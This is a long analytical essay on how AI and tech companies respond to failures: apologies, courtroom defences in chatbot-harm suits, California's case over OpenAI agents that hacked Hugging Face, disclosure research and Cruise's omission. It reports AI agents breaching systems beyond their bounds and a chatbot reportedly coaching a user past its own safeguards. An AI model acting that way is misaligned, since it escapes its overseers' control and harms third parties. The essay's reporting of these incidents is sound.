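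The wording of an apology determines how far it commits the company. Microsoft's "hard at work" commits it to no more than the pharmacy chain's "working hard" did, while a more specific apology may count as an admission in court. These experiments cannot show whether companies that apologise go on to repair more than companies that deny. To find out, researchers would have to follow real companies for months after the apology and test their systems again.

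## How do companies defend themselves in court and before investigators?

A company can apologise publicly for a failure and still deny in court that it is legally liable. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised because the company had not alerted police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven months later OpenAI's lawyers asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing in part that the company had no duty to alert anyone, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un a juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a company can regret not doing something that the law did not require.

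Such cases have become common. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* counted more than 40 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Plaintiffs then filed 30 more Tumbler Ridge suits on a single day in September 2026.

Companies first raise many of these defences in a motion to dismiss. At that stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether the system was safe. If the judge dismisses the case, the company also avoids discovery, the next stage, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

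| Defence | What the company asks the court to decide | Must the court examine safety? |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | Did the user break the rules, or use the system in a way nobody could foresee? | Partly, because a safe design allows for foreseeable misuse |
| No causation | Would the harm have happened anyway? | Partly, because the court must look at what the system did |
| No duty | Did the law require the company to protect or warn this person? | Usually not |
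| Free speech | Does the US Constitution protect the system's output? | No |
| Platform immunity | Did somebody else create the content? | No |
| Wrong forum | Should another court hear the case? | No |
| Arbitration | Did the two sides agree to a private hearing? | No, though the arbitrator may |
| Settlement | Nothing, since the parties end the case themselves | No |

### Misuse and causation: Raine and Benavides

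Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyer says the chatbot answered his questions about methods and offered to help him write a farewell letter. The family sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed "improper use" of ChatGPT and denied that the chatbot was a direct cause of the death, according to *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025). The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users to seek advice on self-harm and warn them not to treat the chatbot as their only source of information.

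But in August OpenAI had acknowledged that the model's safety training can weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might direct users to a crisis line when they first mention suicide but fail to protect them later. Adam's family says something close to this happened to him.

The admission makes the plea less convincing but doesn't defeat it, because a user can break the terms of a product that also has a defect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to people who say they want to kill themselves, so it clearly expected some of them to use it, regardless of its terms of use. A court could reasonably call their behaviour foreseeable.

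OpenAI also changed the product while it fought the case. It introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. Earlier that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said the company was responsive to his concerns about children and was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Within about three months, OpenAI admitted a weakness, changed ChatGPT and denied liability for a death that the family attributes to the same weakness. There appears to be no ruling yet on the misuse defense.

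A federal jury in Miami has already weighed a similar defence in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver, who was reaching for his dropped phone, was solely to blame. In August 2025 the jury found the driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

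The jurors thus accepted that the driver had misused the car but still found Tesla partly at fault. Misuse is usually a question of degree, and to judge it a court has to examine what the designers did about behaviour they could expect. Of the defences in the table, misuse and causation bring a court closest to considering whether the system was safe.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. According to one of the lawsuits, they flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account and considered telling the police but did not, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The company says the conversations did not show the "imminent and credible risk" it requires before reporting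 a user. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The two sides dispute who decided against calling the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. One plaintiff attributes the decision to the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove directly.

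Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators report to him and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks NPR quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended calling the police. OpenAI's internal records could probably settle both points, and no court has made a finding on either.

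OpenAI could win its motion of 18 November without the judge deciding whether ChatGPT had a defect. California law can oblige a psychotherapist to protect people whom a patient threatens, and one plaintiff, a victim's husband, argued that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also reports this argument. The lawyers added that ChatGPT is a constantly changing online service and so falls outside the law on defective products.

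One reasonable objection to a broad duty to warn is that a company facing a lawsuit for every threat it missed would have good reason to read more private conversations and report more harmless people to the police. Kwon says that his teams try to protect privacy while they look for signs of violence. But the objection concerns what OpenAI should do once it has a warning, and has little bearing on how ChatGPT replied to Van Rootselaar. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has called ChatGPT's response to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems a central question in the litigation.

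In the part of the motion that deals with the facts, OpenAI's lawyers say that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. (The province and the school district count more than 29,000, perhaps because they include ChatGPT's replies.) These figures support the argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen this attack. They also show that closing Van Rootselaar's first account did not keep her off ChatGPT, since she was still using it months later.

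OpenAI has raised similar defences in Florida, where survivors and victims' families say ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Its lawyers argue it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the June 2025 flag makes it harder for OpenAI to say it could not have known.

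### Free speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with its chatbot. If a court fully accepted this argument, it could dismiss a claim no matter how dangerous the conversation had been.

The best-known test of the free-speech defense so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbots in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

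Tech Justice Law Project, which is on Garcia's side, called the decision "truly historic". The group summarized it as holding that Character.AI's language model is a product and that the First Amendment does not apply. This overstates Conway's ruling, which left the company free to raise the speech argument again with more evidence. The group does acknowledge that the company may assert its users' free-speech rights.

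Those rights are the more persuasive part of the defence. People use chatbots to read about politics, medicine and religion, and a company that could be sued over any harmful sentence might block whole subjects. The free-speech group FIRE backed an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), noting that civil liability can threaten First Amendment rights just as government regulation can. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting, however, argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Much depends on whether courts can separate conduct from speech. A company's decision about when its chatbot should end a conversation looks like product design, but it also determines which words the user receives.

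The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question. Conway's order remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It fits social networks better than chatbots, because the company's own model writes a chatbot's replies. An AI company that invoked it would have to argue that the user, or the people who wrote the training data, provided the words.

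Section 230 has limits even for traditional platforms. Users sued Meta over casino-style games that other companies offered on Facebook, and Meta asked the court to dismiss the whole complaint under Section 230. According to Meta's appeal brief (Meta, 2026), the judge agreed that the law barred liability for hosting and promoting the games but not for processing players' purchases in them. Meta is appealing the second part of the ruling. If courts treat AI companies the same way, claims about a company's own acts, such as how it trained a model, would be the hardest to block. The case is only a rough guide, though, because it doesn't concern AI safety.

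### Wrong forum

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in British Columbia. Judge Corley has to decide which country's courts are better placed to hear them, and she can grant the request without considering ChatGPT. The company has a fair point, since the shooting, the victims and the police investigation are all in Canada.

The province nevertheless wants the case to stay in California. It argues that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said the province sued in California because that is where OpenAI knew what was happening in the chats (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Corley scheduled a hearing on the request for 17 December 2026.

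In another Canadian case, OpenAI argued for the opposite move. When news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement, it argued that the United States was clearly the better place to hear the case. Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal for Ontario rejected this argument in November 2026. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI argued that most of the alleged copying took place outside Ontario, whereas the shooting took place in British Columbia. But each move would take the case away from the court the plaintiffs chose. Companies in every industry try this, and it reveals little about how seriously they take a failure.

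OpenAI also failed to stop a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The company objected that his family was pursuing a parallel suit in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April 2026 that the claims differed enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

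### Arbitration and confidential settlement

Arbitration moves a dispute from a public court to a private decision-maker, usually because the customer accepted a clause in the terms of use. The arbitrator may examine safety thoroughly, but outsiders may never see the evidence or the result. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft tried and failed to send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. Their complaint was about competition, not injuries. The defence is weaker against bystanders such as the pupils at Tumbler Ridge, who did not agree to arbitration by being in the same school as a ChatGPT user.

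A settlement can end a case at any point. It may suit a family, since a trial can take years and expose painful private messages, but it can also leave public questions about the company's conduct unanswered. The parties in *Garcia* did not publish their terms, and no jury will now hear how Character Technologies designed and tested its chatbots for teenagers.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the 30 new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Eby was an opponent who was preparing to sue OpenAI himself, and Kwon says the company is engaging with the process in good faith. If the talks had produced a confidential deal, the public might have learnt much less about the shooter's conversations.

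### California's case against OpenAI

A state attorney general can subpoena a company's documents before deciding whether to sue, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to get past a motion to dismiss before demanding them. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

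California's case concerns OpenAI's testing of its models. In September 2026, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and around the end of that month he served the company with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

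Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes his complaint that the subpoenas drew "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts that flattered the company, and several dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about them. It describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least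 80 "cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

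The reply does not directly answer the charge about the subpoenas. OpenAI chose what to cover in its published reports, so even an excellent report may not answer the questions the state asked in its subpoenas. But the lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the first subpoena, and companies often need longer than that to search and review large numbers of documents. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI obstructed the inquiry or broke the law.

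In a copyright case, OpenAI had to send a representative to answer questions under oath on its behalf. Magistrate Judge Wang found that the representative was not properly prepared, and that the objections and his answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The finding makes Bonta's allegation somewhat easier to believe, but it does not show that OpenAI did the same to him.

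### When a defence keeps others from learning

Jay Edelson, the lawyer for the Raine family and many of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of trying to shift the blame to everyone else. A responsible company can still contest such claims, and Edelson is asking too much if he means that it should not. Plaintiffs can be wrong about what happened, as Kwon says they are about Lehane, and a company that could not defend itself would end up paying for harms it did not cause. A company can also fix its product while it defends itself. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT before it filed its answer in *Raine*. It also says it strengthened its safeguards after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, though outsiders have only its word for this.

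Arguments about misuse or causation can help outsiders learn about the failure, because both sides have to bring evidence. Outsiders learn less from motions about duty, speech or immunity, because a successful one ends the case before discovery and the company's records stay closed. It is hard to blame the company for that, since the law deliberately spares defendants the cost of discovery when a claim has no legal basis. But the company shouldn't then present its victory as proof that the system was safe.

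A company does far more damage when it keeps evidence from people who are entitled to it. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find them. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla's lawyers admitted to clumsy handling but denied hiding anything. Even if that is true, the plaintiffs went years without the best record of what Autopilot had detected, as would have any outside engineer who wanted to know why the car didn't stop.

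OpenAI is also resisting requests for information about Tumbler Ridge. Sharma says it refused to show the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for its investigation, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is contesting this order while telling a Californian judge that British Columbia is the right place to examine the shooting. It is entitled to seek the review, and the order may turn out to be too broad.

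Some secrecy protects people other than the company. OpenAI asked Corley to keep the chat logs sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. On 3 December 2026 she rejected all three arguments. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, the RCMP took no position, and the provincial government wanted the logs unsealed. She let the parties black out one name and instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and ordered them to file the rest publicly by 8 December.

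The logs are directly relevant to safety. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Outsiders need to read the conversations to check that claim.

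## Does candour cost a company more than silence?

Lawyers usually advise a company to say little after a failure, for good reasons. American courts generally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but a plaintiff may use almost anything the defendant has said. An opponent can also demand written findings, as Capital One's customers did with the Mandiant report. An open account may also reach people who didn't know the company had harmed them. When the pharmacy chain warned 212 other customers about their wrong doses, it gave each of them a reason to call a lawyer.

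The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's own account against it. OpenAI has said that it learnt of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and the complaint cites this as a sign of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

Candour carries a real risk, but evidence from medicine suggests that lawyers overstate it for organisations that also pay for the harm and fix its cause. The self-driving car company Cruise found that disclosing only part of what happened can also be very expensive.

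### The companies' own words in the nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

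The groups' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, argues that companies may not release products "they know are unsafe in any respect", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. An executive's warning helps him prove that a company knew. Another nonprofit also seeks to prove knowledge in a separate suit, which accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

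Warnings of this kind fill the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups quote Sam Altman's 2015 blog post, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also quote:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%
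- Elon Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon"
- a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity"
- Mark Zuckerberg, who raised the problem of keeping control over superintelligence
- an Anthropic filing for investors, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident

Anthropic made that filing on 10 November, and the groups were quoting it in court two days later.

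The companies' incident reports are much less prominent. The groups describe the Hugging Face attack without citing a source, then name four more incidents. AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups cite the *New York Times*, BBC News, ABC News and Reuters for these four incidents, but no company report.

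On this evidence, general predictions about AI have given the plaintiffs more to quote than honest accounts of particular failures. Some of the news stories may rest on what the companies disclosed, though, so a company that kept quiet might have kept an incident out of the complaint. It might still have been sued, because the plaintiffs also sued Google, Meta and SpaceX, even though all four of the named incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic.

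Staying silent was not fully possible either. A company that offers shares to the public must disclose material risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left a risk of that size out of its filing. A company also cannot control what former staff say. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the groups also cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official.

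Platkin says that the companies must "match their rhetoric with action", which is the part of his case that should most worry a candid company. If its executives call a technology potentially catastrophic and go on building it in the same way, their warnings become evidence against them. The danger is that if the groups win, executives will learn to stop warning people and carry on building. The groups could reply that they are attacking the conduct, and that the quotations only show that the companies understood what they were doing.

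So far, the companies' candour has led to a lawsuit that they may well win. When Bot Mutiny wrote about the case on 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Cautious promises can attract lawsuits too. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that people who use AI in Florida and California have sued four of the same companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, claiming that they broke competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down together. These companies are also accused of developing AI too fast. A lawyer who looks for risk in a public statement about AI will nearly always find some, so "say nothing risky" is a rather unhelpful rule.

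### Rule 407 protects the repair better than the explanation

American law already gives companies some protection when they fix a fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might put off a repair until the trial was over. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since people learn from accidents nobody could have foreseen.

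The rule still lets a plaintiff bring up a repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. If the pharmacy chain told a jury that no test could have caught the fault in its chatbot, the injured woman's lawyer could point to the test the chain introduced a week later.

Explanations are more exposed. Suppose that the chain publishes these two sentences:

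> "Our staff skipped the dosage test because the release was late. We now block any release that has not passed the test."

The second sentence describes a measure that would have made the overdose less likely, so Rule 407 stops the lawyer from using it to prove fault. The lawyer can probably read the first sentence to the jury, because it describes what went wrong beforehand, and writing that down did not by itself make anyone safer. A federal appeals court drew roughly this line in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), when it declined to extend the rule to tests and reports made after an accident. But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), another appeals court treated a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure and kept it out.

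The rule also limits only what a federal court may admit as evidence. A plaintiff can still demand documents about the repair in discovery, and regulators and reporters can draw their own conclusions from it. State courts follow their own rules. California's is similar, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the plaintiff need not prove negligence. This matters to AI developers because many of the lawsuits against them are filed in California.

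A company opposing an injunction has a strong reason to describe what it has changed, in enough detail for a judge to believe it, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. When Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company's spokesperson said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

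In an ordinary injury case, though, the company has an incentive to repair the system without saying why. That would help its next customers, but other developers whose systems have the same fault would learn nothing.

### What lawyers' control does to an inquiry

Privilege can cover the explanation that Rule 407 does not protect, if lawyers run the inquiry. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods use interviews to describe how this works after a data breach. Companies often call a law firm before anyone else, and the technical investigators then report to the lawyers, as Mandiant did at Capital One.

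The lawyers do more than discourage a final report. Schwarcz and colleagues found that they often:

- told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security
- restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff
- limited how many people inside the company could see the conclusions
- insisted on investigators who had little familiarity with the client's network

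An investigator the company has not used before is safer in court, although one who already knows the network should find the fault faster. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before its breach, which helped persuade the court that Mandiant's report was ordinary business.

Lawyers also refused to give written findings to insurers and regulators, because sharing a document can forfeit its legal protection. Insurers see breaches at thousands of companies and would be well placed to learn which defences work, but they have much less to learn from without the findings.

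The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do and why, because people on different sides of the process described the same habits, but they are weaker evidence of how common each habit is. Schwarcz and colleagues did not compare later breaches at companies that wrote full reports and companies that didn't, so the conclusion that privilege makes companies less secure is an inference, though a very plausible one. They propose protecting the confidentiality of an inquiry whether or not a lawyer runs it, and in exchange requiring companies to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis.

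This comparison applies to AI developers more directly than the others here. When a developer's agents break into another company, the inquiry is a cybersecurity one, and the same kinds of law firm and investigator are likely to take part. The lack of a report might do even more damage than after an ordinary breach, because the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model. Outsiders can't easily study that training, and rival developers who train their models in similar ways need to know about the cause.

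But unlike most breached banks, AI laboratories employ researchers who want to understand their models and publish what they find. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, even though lawsuits were easy to foresee. Legal privilege belongs to the client, so a company can waive it if it decides that publishing matters more.

### Two findings from medicine

Hospitals used to get much the same advice from their lawyers. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System instead began looking for its own errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation where it judged itself at fault. It still defended care it considered reasonable.

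Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the hospital's claims before and after the programme, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
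| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's average monthly liability costs, adjusted for the number of patient encounters, fell by about 59%. Payments to patients and legal expenses fell by similar proportions.

The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Boothman also ran the programme he helped to evaluate. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that the hospital disclosed its errors without increasing its claims and costs, but that addresses the main worry a lawyer would have about disclosure.

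A later study with a better design supports it. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any of them.

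The evidence on apology laws is less encouraging. These laws stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, though most protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. By the time McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) published *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, 39 states and the District of Columbia had such a law. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

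McMichael and colleagues estimated the effect of these laws by comparing states that had them with states that did not. They used a national insurer's records of claims against 90% of American physicians in one specialty over eight years. The laws increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

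Their explanation is that an apology can tell a patient about an error she would never have noticed. She can't quote the apology in court, but she can hire a lawyer, who then looks for other evidence. Surgical errors are more often obvious, so a surgeon's apology reveals less. The data fit this account but do not prove it, because the insurer's records did not show which doctors had apologised.

A Michigan patient received the same unwelcome news, but she also received an explanation and, if the hospital was at fault, an offer of money. This removed much of her reason to sue. The apology laws changed only a rule of evidence and did not require anyone to investigate, pay or improve anything. The two results are therefore reasonably consistent. Telling people about an error creates claims, and a programme that pays fair claims early can settle them cheaply.

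This also suggests that what a patient learns from an apology is a greater legal risk than her lawyer quoting it in court. If quotation were the main danger, the laws should have made apologising safer, and they didn't. A company that words its apology very carefully but offers nothing with it may be guarding against the lesser risk.

Michigan's approach should suit an AI developer best when the victim is known and the fault is fairly clear, as with Hugging Face, which could identify what the agents had reached and put a price on the cleanup. It suits a case like Tumbler Ridge much less well, because the two sides dispute whether the chatbot caused the harm, and the losses are enormous. The Michigan hospital also employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organisation could admit an error, pay for it and change the procedure. A developer and a pharmacy chain that runs its model would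 first have to agree on who was at fault.

No offer of compensation would satisfy the four nonprofits. They say they have had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, but they want development to stop.

### Cruise and the cost of leaving something out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

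Cruise told reporters about the human driver and about how hard its own car had braked. It did not mention the dragging, and the video it showed them ended before that point. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met officials the next day.

In those meetings, Cruise's staff played the full video, or tried to, and relied on it to show the officials what had happened instead of telling them. A bad internet connection probably kept some of the officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it had seen only the first part of the video and had learnt of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this.

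These details come largely from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to investigate. Its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived them. Readers may discount the second finding because the firm was working for the company, but the rest of the report is too critical to dismiss easily as a defence. In this case, Cruise published the lawyers' report.

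The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe enough, and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Fines followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, for a false report to federal investigators | $500,000 |

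The fines total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The omission can't account for all of this. The dragging was a serious fault, and California might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described it at the start of the first meeting. When General Motors withdrew, it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. Still, a human driver had caused the original collision, so Cruise began with a better case than most companies have after an accident. But once officials believed Cruise had misled them, they had little reason to trust anything else it told them about its cars.

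AI developers have less to fear from a regulator than Cruise did, because they generally need no permit to train or release a model in the United States. No agency could have stopped OpenAI's work as quickly as California stopped Cruise's cars. The Department of Justice's case against Cruise is more relevant to AI developers, because any company can commit a crime by giving federal investigators a false report.

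A partial account is also risky for a company that has no permit to lose. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. There may be an innocent reason for the difference, such as a narrower definition or cases that OpenAI found later. But a company that publishes a number will have to explain any larger one that comes out, and it would do better to explain its definition when it first publishes.

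## How do companies treat the people who report failures?

A partial account like Cruise's holds only until someone discloses what was left out, and many of the company's own employees could have done so. Outside researchers can find flaws in an AI product by testing it, employees may have seen internal warnings, and campaign groups can take what they learn from both to lawmakers. A company can discourage these people by closing a researcher's account, firing an employee or demanding a campaign group's emails. It may also have a good reason for these actions, such as protecting users' data.

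### Outside researchers and the terms of service

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which the company's rules usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A company can enforce its terms by closing the researcher's account, which ends the research because most prominent models require an account. Some companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

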